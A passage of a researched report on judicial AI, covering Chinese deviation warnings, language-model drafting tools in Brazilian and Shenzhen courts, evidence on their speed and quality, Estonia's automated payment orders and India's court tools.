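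Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If judges also recorded that opinion, a court could learn much more from how often they accept the AI's recommendations. If the recommendations came closer to the judges' initial sentences, that would suggest the AI was forecasting better. Final sentences that moved from the judge's initial figure towards the recommendation would suggest that the recommendation influenced the judge. To learn whether the sentences were better, the court would still need trusted sentences to compare them with, for instance from experienced judges who decided the same cases without seeing the recommendation or the initial figure.

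### Must a judge explain in writing why they rejected the AI's advice?

In July 2022, Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. If this were a national rule, Chinese judges would have far less freedom to ignore the software than statements by the Supreme People's Court suggest.

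Chen's article was about *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the director of the SPC's information centre and his colleagues. The paper contains neither duty. It presents similar-case recommendation as one form of assistance, alongside cataloguing files, suggesting statutes, helping to write documents and correcting errors in them. Chen's article also makes stronger claims than the paper on other points. Chen wrote that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third, whereas Xu and colleagues claimed a reduction of over 30 percent in clerical work. Chen described software that alters perceived human errors in a verdict, but the paper refers only to "intelligent error correction for judicial documents". Xu and colleagues also report that the systems are available on every judge's desktop,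 which does not mean that every judge uses them in every case.

The claim does resemble some real duties. Du describes SPC opinions on judicial accountability that told judges to search for similar cases before making a judgment, under a "compulsory" search and reporting mechanism. The 2020 guidance is narrower. Library of Congress' *China* (2020) also describes it as requiring a search only in certain cases. A judge must search when:

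- somebody proposes sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee
- the relevant legal principles are unclear or conflict
- a court president or division head demands a search
- other relevant circumstances call for one

After searching for similar cases, the judge must record in the case file which platform they used, how they searched and how they used the results. If a party or prosecutor cites a guiding case, the judge must also state in the judgment whether they referred to it and why. If a party cites any other past ruling, the judge may answer orally. These rules cover the use of past rulings, and the guidance creates no general duty to explain why a judge rejected a computer's suggestion.

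Deviation warnings come closer to what Chen reported. Luo combined fieldwork with document analysis in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* and found that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed. Shanghai prosecutors who approve an arrest against 206's recommendation may similarly have to justify the decision or undergo a later accountability check. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that, in several systems, judges are free to disregard the recommended sentence. These findings are compatible, because a judge can be free to reject a recommendation and still have to explain why. They may also come from different courts.

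Practice varies because courts use different systems. Under Chinese budget rules, the SPC and local courts pay for their systems separately, so each court usually builds and runs its own. *Exemplifying Objective Information Theory* (Xu, 2023) reports more than 13,000 information systems across over 3,000 courts and their local branches, most of them relatively independent of one another. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes courts and prosecutors' offices across the country developing their own AI platforms. Papagianneas attributes the differences to a common method of Chinese reform, in which the centre sets goals and local bodies experiment. Large cities have led and lower courts have lagged. Even Shenzhen, which built its drafting system on the SPC's language model, did some further development of its own. Nobody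 appears to have published a count of the courts that issue deviation warnings, or of those that require a written reply.

### Consistency or conformity

Supporters of these tools point to defendants who did the same thing but received very different sentences because they had different judges. A defendant can cite similar cases to argue for a similar sentence. The Supreme People's Court Monitor expected the 2020 guidance to make litigation more predictable, and Wu and Lin, despite their criticisms, found that the 206 system seems to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentencing more consistent. Similar cases could also protect a judge under pressure from a local official to favour a company, because the judge could show how other courts have ruled on the same question.

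Luo argues that the tools remove judgment as well as arbitrariness. Court authorities often define what counts as a similar case, and the alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges start from a recommended result and look for precedents to support it, so unusual cases end up with standard answers. Luo also thinks appeals lose some of their value because the first decision already seems validated by the algorithm. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo's article doesn't include figures on how often judges change a draft after a warning, which are needed to estimate the size of the effect.

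The SPC answers that the judge still decides. It wrote this into its 2022 opinions on AI, and its president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must keep an assistive role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). A supporter could add that a judge who gets a warning is only asked to give a reason, and that judges in many countries have to do so when they depart from earlier rulings.

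Under the practice Luo describes, a judge who departs from the prediction explains why to a court leader, who usually has influence over the judge's career. An explanation in a published judgment would instead go to the parties, who can appeal. The search report doesn't help the parties much either, because according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, it may form part of the confidential trial report, which they and their lawyers can't read. Departing from the prediction also brings the judge extra work and attention, while accepting it requires no explanation. Chinese judges already try to limit their personal risk under the rules on judicial responsibility, so even a requirement that is easy to satisfy may change what they do.

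The tools could make sentences more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose that judges' sentences for an offence range from 14 to 26 months, with an average of 20. If every judge moves halfway towards the average to avoid trouble, the range shrinks to between 17 and 23. This is an improvement if the differences came from the judges' temperaments, but if they came from the facts of the cases, the defendant who deserved 14 months now serves 17. The new sentences also enter the database, where they make a future sentence of 14 months look more unusual. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to read a sample of the cases and check whether facts that the software doesn't record justified the original differences.

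Papagianneas and Junius think that many foreign scholars treat tighter control over judges as an unfortunate side effect, when it may be one of the aims. The SPC's 2022 opinions support this view. They list deviation warnings under court management, together with detecting irregularities and preventing corruption, rather than among the tools that help a judge decide a case. This makes it hard to defend the warnings as merely a convenience for judges. It doesn't settle whether litigants are better off, because closer supervision could restrain conscientious judges as well as corrupt ones.

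Control may also pass to the companies that build the software. Chen quotes a Chinese law professor who warns that technology companies and capital could erode judicial power. Hundreds of officials told iFlytek which legal standards to apply in 206, which partly addresses this concern. But programmers still had to turn those standards into variables, weights and thresholds. Wu and Lin report that the algorithms remain closed because the companies claim them as trade secrets. Defence lawyers have no access to 206 and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it. Wu and Lin recommend giving them access. A lawyer could then add a mitigating fact the software missed, run the prediction again and show the judge how much the recommended sentence changes.

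## How do language models draft rulings, and what is known about the drafts?

A drafting tool uses a language model to summarise the case file or write a first version of the ruling, which the judge then edits and signs. It is used earlier than a deviation warning, which concerns a sentence that the judge has already chosen. Brazil's two highest courts, several other Brazilian courts and the courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, run such tools. They have published very little about the quality of the drafts, though a good deal about how much people use the tools.

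### From case file to signed ruling

In the airline case from the first section, a drafting tool would start by collecting the text of the petition, the airline's reply and the attachments. Scanned pages go through character recognition, as they do in VICTOR. If the software can't read a photo of the boarding pass, every later step works without it, and the finished draft doesn't show that it was left out.

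The model then condenses the file into each side's claims and the points in dispute. Brazilian judgments normally open with such a report, so a good summary can go straight into the ruling. The Shenzhen system also suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, a feature the court considers most useful for inexperienced judges, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). At Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), a 2026 rule change provides for lawyers to attach a structured summary to their petitions. The summaries should make files easier to sort, but they also let each party supply a ready-made version of the case.

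The next step is to find the relevant law. Models sometimes invent citations when they have no sources in their input, so many courts use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database of statutes or rulings and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. ChatJT, a chatbot for Brazil's labour courts, draws on all of those courts' decisions and on the documents in the user's own cases. Retrieval makes invented citations rarer because the model can copy real ones, but these may not fit the case. A search by text similarity can return a ruling that differs on the decisive point.

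The model writes the draft from the summary, the retrieved passages and the judge's instructions. The judge might tell it to award the passenger the hotel bill, reject the claim for distress and follow the judge's usual structure. These instructions vary a lot. In Logos, the STJ's tool, each justice's office can write its own commands and share them with other offices. Ferrari reports in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI* that ChatJT's users created nearly 17,000 custom assistants in its first eight months and shared only about 429 of them. A court can't learn how well such a tool drafts from a single test, because the quality of the same model's drafts may depend on which office wrote the instructions.

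Small error rates at each step add up. Suppose that extraction, summary, retrieval and drafting each go right in 95 percent of cases, and that their errors are independent. All four then go right in 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of cases, so nearly one draft in five contains a mistake. The judge who edits the draft has to find these mistakes, and can catch those from the early steps only by going back to the case file.

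### Who chooses the outcome?

Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, has studied the Shenzhen system since its early days and met about twenty of its judges and developers in 2024. He told Yicai that in the system's main function, the judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Liu expects this order to last at least ten years, partly because he thinks AI can't yet judge facts and partly because Chinese law holds the judge responsible for the ruling.

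His first reason may not last that long, given how fast the models are improving. The second doesn't depend on what they can do.

When the judge decides before the model drafts the ruling, the judge keeps control of the outcome, but Liu sees a risk that he and other researchers call an echo of bias. The model supplies well-organised reasons for whatever the judge has decided, even if the decision is wrong. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes find that the argument doesn't work and change their minds, and the tool may take that opportunity away. Liu says there isn't enough evidence yet to confirm this.

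If the judge asks for a draft before deciding, the model has to pick an outcome, and automation bias becomes the main worry. I think the Shenzhen sequence, in which the judge decides first, is safer, consistent with Wu and Lin's advice that judges form an opinion before consulting the AI. Liu's concern would look stronger if judges recorded their preliminary decisions and almost never changed them after reading the model's reasons.

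### Five tools compared

The Supreme Federal Court (STF) and the CNJ describe MARIA in their *Prestação de Contas da Gestão* (2025), an account of two years of management. They chose MARIA after 23 companies and other organisations presented solutions in response to a public call. Galileu comes from the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul and can also detect hidden text in filings. Assis belongs to the state court of Rio de Janeiro. The main source for Logos is STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026), which covers August 2024 to August 2026.

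| Tool | Tasks | Model | Users | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | Analyses case files, answers questions about them, helps write decisions | Tool built in-house; base model not named | Offices of the 33 justices; over 1,100 staff trained | 261,117 decisions, February 2025 to June 2026 |
| MARIA | Drafts headnotes and reports on appeals; makes a first analysis of complaints that a court has disobeyed the STF | Built with private companies | STF justices and staff | Not stated |
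| Galileu | Drafts judgments | Not stated | Labour judges and staff | 1,954 drafts in April 2025 |
| Assis | Supports judges, clerks and other staff in their core work | Not stated | Rio de Janeiro state court | Not stated |
| Shenzhen system | Summarises facts and disputed points, suggests questions, drafts reasons | Chinese language model, further trained on legal texts | Shenzhen's intermediate and district courts | Over 600,000 cases since June 2024 |

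The figures measure different things. Galileu's is a number of drafts, some of which judges may have discarded. The STJ counts decisions that staff drafted with the help of Logos's main functions, which could mean anything from a full draft to a few questions about the file. The court issued 781,783 decisions in 2025, and if it kept up that rate, Logos played some part in roughly one in four. Officials in Shenzhen count cases assisted by a system that covers the whole process from filing to enforcement, so the 600,000 cases may include many in which it wrote none of the ruling.

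MARIA's tasks are narrower than those of the other tools. A headnote summarises a decision the court has already made, and since 2024 the CNJ has recommended a standard format that covers the facts, the legal question, the reasons and the result. A justice can compare a draft headnote with the decision in a few minutes. The report on an appeal is harder to check, because it condenses a whole file that the justice may not have read. Of these tasks, the first analysis of a complaint comes closest to influencing the outcome.

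The tools also differ in who built them. Depieri and Meier list Palantir, H2O.AI and JusBrasil among the companies behind MARIA. The STJ stresses that Logos runs in an environment it controls and doesn't make the court dependent on outside firms. In Shenzhen, the intermediate court worked with a Chinese AI company and assigned eleven judges full-time to make sure the system's functions matched what judges needed. Yicai describes the original base model as a leading Chinese model of the time, about the size of GPT-3.5, which was behind the first version of ChatGPT. The previous section, however, described a system built on the Supreme People's Court's own model. The two accounts may refer to different dates, since Shenzhen has updated and added to its base models since the launch.

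All of these courts want to expand their use of these tools. The Supreme People's Court has added the Shenzhen functions to its national case platform, and 23 courts were testing them in June 2026 ahead of a general rollout. In August an STJ committee asked for proposals to use Logos in the court's coordination units as well (STJ, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética*, 2026). In November, Bonin's *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported that the STJ would train the justices to use AI. Until then most of the training had gone to their staff, so the person instructing the model is probably often a clerk.

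### What the courts have published about quality

None of the five courts appears to have published how often judges accept, edit or correct the drafts.

The STJ's chapter on AI covers output, training and investment but contains no figures on edits or errors. The court evidently can collect and publish a quality measure, because the same document reports one for a different unit, the office that screens out inadmissible appeals. By March 2026, the court's panels of justices had upheld 98.47 percent of that office's decisions to reject an appeal.

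The STF and CNJ list MARIA's functions but not its results. The labour court in Rio Grande do Sul publicised Galileu's daily average of 108.5 drafts, but this figure measures speed. No figures on the volume or quality of Assis's drafts seem to be public.

Many judges in Shenzhen told Liu that their impression is that the model hardly ever invents statutes, and he considers the risk of factual errors very low. One reason he gives is that the reasoning in a Chinese judgment is not allowed to cite past rulings, so the model only has to retrieve statutes. This slightly overstates the restriction, since judges must respond in the judgment when a party cites a guiding case. A draft can also quote the right article but apply it to a fact that the evidence doesn't support.

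Judges disagree about where the system helps. Some who handle small loan disputes have little interest in it because their cases need hardly any reasoning. One judge found it less useful for very simple and very complex cases, but others who deal with company law already use it for complex disputes. A senior judge valued it for retaining details that people overlook. The small-loan judges' view casts doubt on hopes for AI in Brazil, many of which concern simple, repetitive claims. Perhaps those judges already have good templates, in which case a language model would add little.

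Outsiders could check some of the Shenzhen drafts if they could read the final judgments. Chinese courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and 11 million in 2025. Liu wants the courts to publish every judgment.

A court could learn a lot from data it already has, because it can store both the machine's draft and the signed ruling. A simple measure is:

edit rate = (words added + words deleted + words replaced) / words in the draft

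The edit rate, the share of a draft's words that the judge changes, is easy to misread. If a judge changes "granted" to "denied" in a 1,000-word draft, the edit rate is only 0.1 percent, even though the draft had the wrong outcome. If a judge rewrites 300 words for style, the rate is 30 percent, even though the draft may have been correct. A low rate can also mean that nobody read the draft carefully. For the rate to be informative, the court would have to sort edits by kind, such as outcome, facts, citations and wording, and have a second person check a sample of the drafts that judges left unchanged.

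Researchers already score generated judgments in more detail than courts report doing. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026) compares each criminal judgment that a model writes with the real one. It checks whether the prison term and fine match, and computes precision and recall for the convictions and legal references. For the reasoning, it uses METEOR and BERTScore, which measure how closely a text resembles a reference text in wording or meaning. The scores for penalties and legal references would be useful to a court. Resemblance is a weaker test, because a draft would still score well if it copied the standard phrases but got one decisive fact wrong.

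Expert grading avoids this problem but costs more. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), examiners graded judgments that language models had written for the entrance exam to Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, a Claude model 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8, all failing scores. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what a court could deploy today. One of the judges' remarks, "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", is still relevant to anyone who reviews drafts. With these tools, fluent writing is no longer evidence that the author understood the case.

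### Does Logos make the STJ faster?

The STJ makes the most specific claim about speed. It says that offices that used Logos in at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25 percent more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024, before the court had Logos.

Other things changed between those dates. From October 2024 the court brought in temporary judges, who worked remotely for the justices' offices while keeping their own courts. These judges numbered up to 350 and wrote more than 210,000 draft decisions and opinions. They started in criminal law, moved into private law in August 2025 and reached public law that December, so all three sections had their help in the second period of the comparison but not in the first. The court also hired 214 staff, most of whom went to the justices' offices.

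The number of cases waiting for a first decision in the three sections fell from 190,869 to 74,718, and the STJ says the temporary judges made a decisive contribution. Some of these judges may have used Logos, so the 261,117 Logos decisions may include some of theirs.

The court gives no result for offices that used Logos less. If their output also rose by 25 percent, Logos probably made no difference. If it rose by 10 percent, Logos could explain up to 15 percentage points of the increase, although the offices that adopted it quickly may already have been better organised. The STJ could make this comparison fairly easily because it assigns most cases by lot, so offices in the same section should receive a similar mix. An even better test would have been to give Logos to a random half of the offices first.

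### Why a falling backlog doesn't settle the matter

CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) puts Brazil's backlog at 80.6 million cases at the end of 2024, down 3.5 million in one year, the largest fall on record. Courts resolved 30.76 million cases in 2025 and received 29.89 million new ones (CNJ, 2026). Nogueira's *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* (2026) reports that year's output as a record. In June 2026 Edson Fachin, who presides over both the STF and the CNJ, cited 75 million cases when he defended the use of AI, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário e cita 75 milhões de processos* (2026).

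But the largest cause of the fall was the closure of old tax suits, which had nothing to do with language models. Towns and states file enormous numbers of suits over unpaid taxes, often for small sums, and many of these had been dormant for years. The STF and CNJ told courts to close suits for up to 10,000 reais with no useful activity for over a year, if the court hadn't reached the debtor or seized any property. They also required authorities to try a cheaper collection procedure before suing. Courts closed about 13 million tax suits between October 2023 and July 2025.

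The whole backlog fell by about 5 million cases, from about 84 million at the end of 2023 to around 79 million in mid-2025. Over nearly the same period, pending tax suits fell by 9.1 million, from 26.9 million to 17.8 million. All other pending cases must therefore have increased by roughly 4 million while courts were rapidly adopting generative AI. This means one can't credit the tools with the fall in the backlog, although it doesn't show that they failed, because the increase in other cases might have been larger without them.

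The same caution applies to single courts. *Justiça do Rio julgou mais de 1 milhão de processos no 1º semestre* (Corrêa, 2026) reports that Rio de Janeiro's state court, which uses Assis, closed about 123 cases for every 100 new ones in the first half of 2026. That ratio counts a case in which Assis helped with a judgment the same as a tax suit that a clerk archived. The STF cut its backlog by 18.8 percent, to 19,118 cases. It attributes this to active management of appeals and its justices' productivity, and doesn't mention MARIA.

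A backlog can also shrink without the remaining cases moving any faster. Closing a dormant tax suit helps the passenger only if it frees a judge's time, and a dormant suit takes up little of it. The CNJ's 2025 target for state courts was to decide every case that had been waiting for 15 years or more, and they reached 33.91 percent of it. Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, reports that Fachin still named delay as one of the courts' main problems in June 2026.

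The causes of changes at the STJ will soon be even harder to identify, because a 2026 law restricts the court's main type of appeal to relevant questions of federal law. If the caseload falls over the next few years, Logos, the new law or both could be the reason.

### A randomised trial in Pakistan

The best evidence on speed comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training on how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third, the control group, got only the general course.

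The researchers then compared districts with more and fewer judges in the first group. A district with the median number resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Judges didn't report working longer hours. Judges with the specific training logged in 56 times on average, compared with 10 times for those who took the general course, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). A court that buys a tool but skips the specific training may get very little for its money.

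The quality of the judgments didn't seem to suffer. Appeals fell slightly, and when a language model compared pairs of judgments, it rated those written after the training as better 59 percent of the time. Two experienced lawyers assessed 90 of the pairs and agreed with the model in 70.6 percent of them, about as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent). The similar rates support using the model in place of a lawyer's opinion, but the lawyers' disagreements show how uncertain that opinion is. Neither the appeal rate nor the comparisons show whether the judgments were right about the facts.

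The 6.3 percent may not apply to Brazil or China. Mehmood and colleagues found that judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing, and that the training steered them towards improving and summarising text and away from generating whole documents. The trial therefore tested a more modest use of AI than Galileu. Pakistani trial judges also have little research or drafting support, so a tool like JudgeGPT probably helps them more than it would help an STJ justice, whose office has 38 staff who can already write drafts.

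### When lawyers use AI too

Even if a tool makes judges faster, it may not shorten the wait, because lawyers can use AI to file more cases. Suppose our passenger has a 40 percent chance of winning 1,500 reais, so the claim is worth 600 on average. It isn't worth filing if a lawyer spends 800 reais preparing it, but it is if a language model cuts that to 200. Some of the additional claims will be abusive, but many will be valid ones that used to be too small to pursue, and courts have no good reason to regret those.

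Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* describes automated claims already meeting automated responses in Brazilian consumer litigation. According to Campos, new cases rose from 25.3 million in 2009 to 40.7 million in 2025, a broader count than the CNJ figure above. The number of judges rose by only 18 percent over those years, so each now receives about 2,500 new cases a year, up from 1,850. The STJ received a record 508,666 cases in 2025.

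It is unclear how much of this growth comes from AI. Filings rose by about 3 percent a year on average between 2009 and 2025, and for most of that time lawyers had no language models. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the change in filings at law firms after they adopted AI with the change over the same period at similar firms that hadn't.

A small rise in filings would cancel the gains, though. On the CNJ's narrower count, courts resolved 870,000 more cases in 2025 than they received, and 2.9 percent more filings would have eliminated that surplus. If drafting tools raised the number of resolved cases by a further 6.3 percent, as in Pakistan, filings would have to grow by 9.4 percent to eliminate the surplus. At the average rate since 2009, that growth would take about three years.

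## What have Estonia and India actually put into use?

Estonia has a largely automated procedure for undisputed debts, which runs on fixed rules. It has no robot judge, despite what articles about court AI often say. Indian courts have used machine translation for years. Their AI research tools are still experiments or pilots, though the same articles often describe the Supreme Court as researching its cases with AI.

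| System | What it is for | Learned model? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian "robot judge" | Deciding small claims | Reported as AI | The ministry denies that it ever existed |
| Estonian payment orders | Collecting undisputed debts | No, fixed rules | In use; automatic orders legal since 2014 |
| Estonian transcription and anonymisation | Writing down hearings, removing names from rulings | Yes | In development in February 2022 |
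| SUPACE (India) | Reading case files, finding precedents | Yes | Experimental in March 2025 |
| SUVAS (India) | Translating judgments | Yes | In use since 2019 |
| LegRAA (India) | Legal research | Yes | Pilot in July 2026 |
| Digital Courts 2.1 (India) | Managing cases, with dictation and translation | Yes, for dictation and translation | Pilot in July 2026 |

### Where the robot judge came from

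The story of Estonia's "robot judge" began with an article in the magazine *Wired* on 25 March 2019, which other outlets soon repeated. Tangermann, in *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, wrote that the Ministry of Justice had officially asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design the system. It would analyse the documents in a small claim and reach a decision, which a human judge could revise. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the system would handle claims below 7,000 euros and that the parties could appeal to a human. The same article described the project as in its infancy.

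Almost three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), and said that the public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition. The ministry's denial can't settle what Velsberg was asked to do in 2019, but no such judge has appeared since. *Robot judge*, the law firm Ellex's summary of an article by the lawyer Karl Joonas Kendla, also states that Estonia uses no AI judges. Kendla argues that giving AI a deciding role would require strict safeguards, because the constitution reserves judging to human judges.

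The denial also suggests how the misunderstanding may have arisen. The ministry did plan to automate the national procedure for payment orders, which handles around half of Estonia's civil cases and which the ministry thought could one day run autonomously. So Estonia wanted computers to handle many small claims, but a payment order doesn't resolve a dispute. The court issues one only if the debtor raises no objection, and nobody weighs any evidence.

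### A payment order, step by step

One department at the Haapsalu courthouse in western Estonia handles all domestic payment orders. An assessment by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) describes the procedure as fully digital. Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure*, the official English text of the code as of 2023, sets out the steps.

An airline passenger in Estonia who wants a 300-euro fare refunded can use the procedure because the airline owes a fixed sum under a contract. The procedure doesn't cover compensation for distress, debts that aren't due yet or claims against bankrupt companies. The total, including interest and fees, may not exceed 8,000 euros.

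The passenger files a digitally signed petition electronically, stating the sum, briefly describing the facts and available evidence, and affirming that the information is honest. The passenger doesn't have to attach the evidence, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the EU's guide to national procedures. The court then has ten working days to deal with the petition.

If the petition meets the conditions, the court sends the airline a "proposal for payment" and a blank objection form. The proposal must include a warning that the court has not fully checked the claim. After receiving the proposal, the airline has 15 days to pay or object, or 30 days if it is abroad. If it does neither, the court issues the order for payment. A bailiff can enforce the order immediately, even if the airline has not received it yet.

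The airline can stop this process by objecting. It doesn't have to give reasons or use a particular form, so a signed sentence saying "I object" is enough. The case then moves to ordinary proceedings before a judge, unless the passenger asked in the petition for it to end at that point. The passenger may have to set out the claim again in full within 14 days, and the airline gets time to answer. If the airline admits that it owes 200 of the 300 euros, the court orders it to pay the 200 and the case continues over the other 100.

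Debtors who miss the deadline can no longer stop the claim with a one-sentence objection. They can appeal within 15 days of receiving the order, but only on certain grounds. One is that the proposal reached them too late through no fault of their own, although they can't use this ground if they signed for it in person or received it electronically. They can also appeal on the grounds that something beyond their control prevented them from objecting, that the creditor wasn't entitled to use the procedure, or that the claim is evidently unjustified. An appeal doesn't stop the bailiff unless the court suspends enforcement.

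### Fixed rules and the data they rely on

Most of the conditions compare numbers or dates that the creditor has entered, so a programmer can write them down directly. In simplified form, a petition over a consumer loan passes if all of these are true:

- total claimed ≤ 8,000 euros
- interest and fees ≤ principal
- due date ≤ filing date
- annual cost of the loan ≤ legal maximum
- late-interest rate ≤ 3 × statutory rate

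None of this requires machine learning. As with the program that distributes warrants in Roraima, someone can find and correct a faulty rule, but until then the rule would affect every similar petition in the same way and could harm thousands of people.

The rules can't detect false numbers. Suppose the legal maximum for a loan's annual cost is 50 percent and a lender charges 70. If the lender enters 45, the program works as intended and the petition passes. Estonia relies on penalties to discourage this. Deliberately giving the court false information can be a crime. Large creditors, which can file petitions by connecting their own computer systems to the court's, can also lose that access. Under the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *Justiitsministri 5. augusti 2015. a määruse nr 26 Maksekäsu kiirmenetluse infosüsteemi asutamine* (2025), a regulation of October 2025, the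 body in charge of the information system can bar a creditor from this channel for three years for submitting false or incomplete data. The code puts the ministry in charge of the system, so the ministry makes this decision, not a judge.

The court doesn't see the loan contract, so the debtor is the person most likely to notice the false number.

### Can an order go out without a human?

Estonia has allowed automatic payment orders since 31 May 2014, five years before the story about its "robot judge". The code allows the courts' information system to issue both the payment proposal and the payment order without a signature, as long as it also checks automatically that the conditions are met. Assistant judges can issue them too. In June 2026 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, voted 56 to 8 to pass a government act on speeding up court proceedings, according to its record of the sitting.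 Automatic payment orders did not depend on that act.

It is less clear how much the courts use this power. In 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice wrote that court officials carried out the procedure, with software tracking deadlines and generating and sending all the documents. People still did some of the checking, such as confirming debtors' addresses, and the ministry described full automation as a plan. IDEAL, an academic project on cross-border debt collection, lists a judge, an assistant judge and the information system as possible issuers of European payment orders in Estonia, but does not report how often each issues them.

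Latvia plans to introduce its own system-generated payment orders, and its justice ministry wrote to Estonia's for advice in October 2025. In the email, *Urgent*, Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025) asked whether Estonia knew of any case in which the system had generated an erroneous order, and whether the debtor would appeal in the usual way. The Latvian officials were worried that a decision generated without a judge or other person might contain a mistake, even a typing error. Estonia does not appear to have published an error rate for its system.

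The number of people ordered to pay money they don't owe matters more than the number of cases in which the software misapplied a rule. It depends largely on whether the people who receive the court's proposals respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that the court sends out 1,000 proposals, of which 950 concern real debts and 50 do not. Nobody pays at this stage, and 10 percent of the people with real debts object anyway, which leaves 855 correct orders. If 80 percent of the people who owe nothing object, the court issues 10 wrong orders, or 1.2 percent of the total. If only 20 percent of them object, it issues 40 wrong orders, or 4.5 percent. The share of wrong orders can therefore almost quadruple without any change in the software.

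To estimate the real share, a court could draw a random sample of unopposed orders, ask the creditors for the contracts and have a judge decide each claim properly. This would check the whole procedure for errors, including the assumption that people who stay silent owe the money.

### When silence was not enough

ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges concluded after long deliberation that the expedited procedure was unsuitable for consumer credit. The large number of petitions had shown that lenders were not following the principles of responsible lending. More than 80,000 people in Estonia have consumer-credit debts. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, agreed that the procedure needed revision.

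The lending was fast and partly automated. In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, a judge describes lenders who check a borrower's income only with the tax authority, without bank statements, and can grant a loan within minutes. When the borrower falls behind, a new loan may consolidate the old ones, with interest and penalties calculated on the whole amount. A collection agency eventually takes the debt to court. A borrower with a dozen such loans may well not know which part of the final sum is lawful, and so may have a good objection without realising it.

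Since 2018 the rules have provided some protection by excluding consumer loans that cost more than the legal maximum and contracts with very high late interest. Both limits are numbers, so they are easy to check automatically. But under EU law, courts should also consider whether other standard terms in a consumer contract are unfair, even if the consumer doesn't raise the point. For instance, a clause that lets the lender add fees whenever it likes might be unfair, but no number in the petition would reveal it.

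The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs acknowledged the problem in a 2026 analysis. It cited earlier findings that the rules of the procedure don't allow Estonian law to be read in line with the EU Court of Justice's decisions, and that parliament would have to amend the code. By then, parliament had made no significant amendment, and the EU court had issued several more rulings on unfair terms since 2019 that also affect Estonian payment orders.

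The procedure's design caused this failure, and better software would not have prevented it. A court official who read every petition carefully would also have missed the unfair terms, because creditors don't have to file the contract. A language model could probably find many unfair clauses today, but it would need the contracts, and requiring creditors to file them would remove much of the simplicity that made the procedure cheap.

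Estonia's Supreme Court has dealt with a similar gap in automated decisions by a public agency. Slides by Ivo Pilving, one of the court's justices, describe environmental permits that a computer system had issued for land in a protected green network. Nobody had programmed the system to consider these areas' special requirements, and the court declared the permits unlawful. In the court's view, an agency may automate standard decisions, even those that involve some discretion, but a human official must decide complex or unusual cases. The payday-loan petitions were harder to sort this way because they looked standard, and the court handling them never saw the contracts that made some of them unusual.

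### Machine learning in Estonian courts

The ministry's 2022 statement names two projects that did use machine learning, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise rulings before publication. Both were still in development at the time.

Transcription software turns a recording into text by estimating which words best fit the sounds and the words around them. Developers usually measure it by the word error rate:

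word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

If a witness says "I did not sign the contract" and the transcription software leaves out "not", the transcript reverses the testimony. If that is the only error in a hearing of 5,000 words, the error rate is just 0.02 percent. A court therefore needs to know how accurately the software transcribes negations, names, dates and sums, as well as its overall error rate, and the parties need access to the recording.

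Anonymisation software has to find every name, address and other identifying detail. Recall matters more than precision, since an unnecessary deletion makes a ruling slightly harder to read but a missed name can expose a victim. Suppose a ruling names someone 40 times and the software has a 98 percent chance of finding each mention. If its misses are independent, the chance of removing all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. Software can do much better by searching for every copy of a name it has found once, but it may still miss a nickname or a misspelling.

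These errors don't decide a case directly, and people can correct the ones they notice. India uses most of its court AI for the same kind of task.

### India's research tools

Indian courts have been computerising since 2007 under the e-Courts project. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* (Mehta and Nayak, 2026) treats the project's three phases as the start of the judiciary's serious experiments with digital technology. The current phase has 535.7 million rupees set aside for new technologies, including AI.

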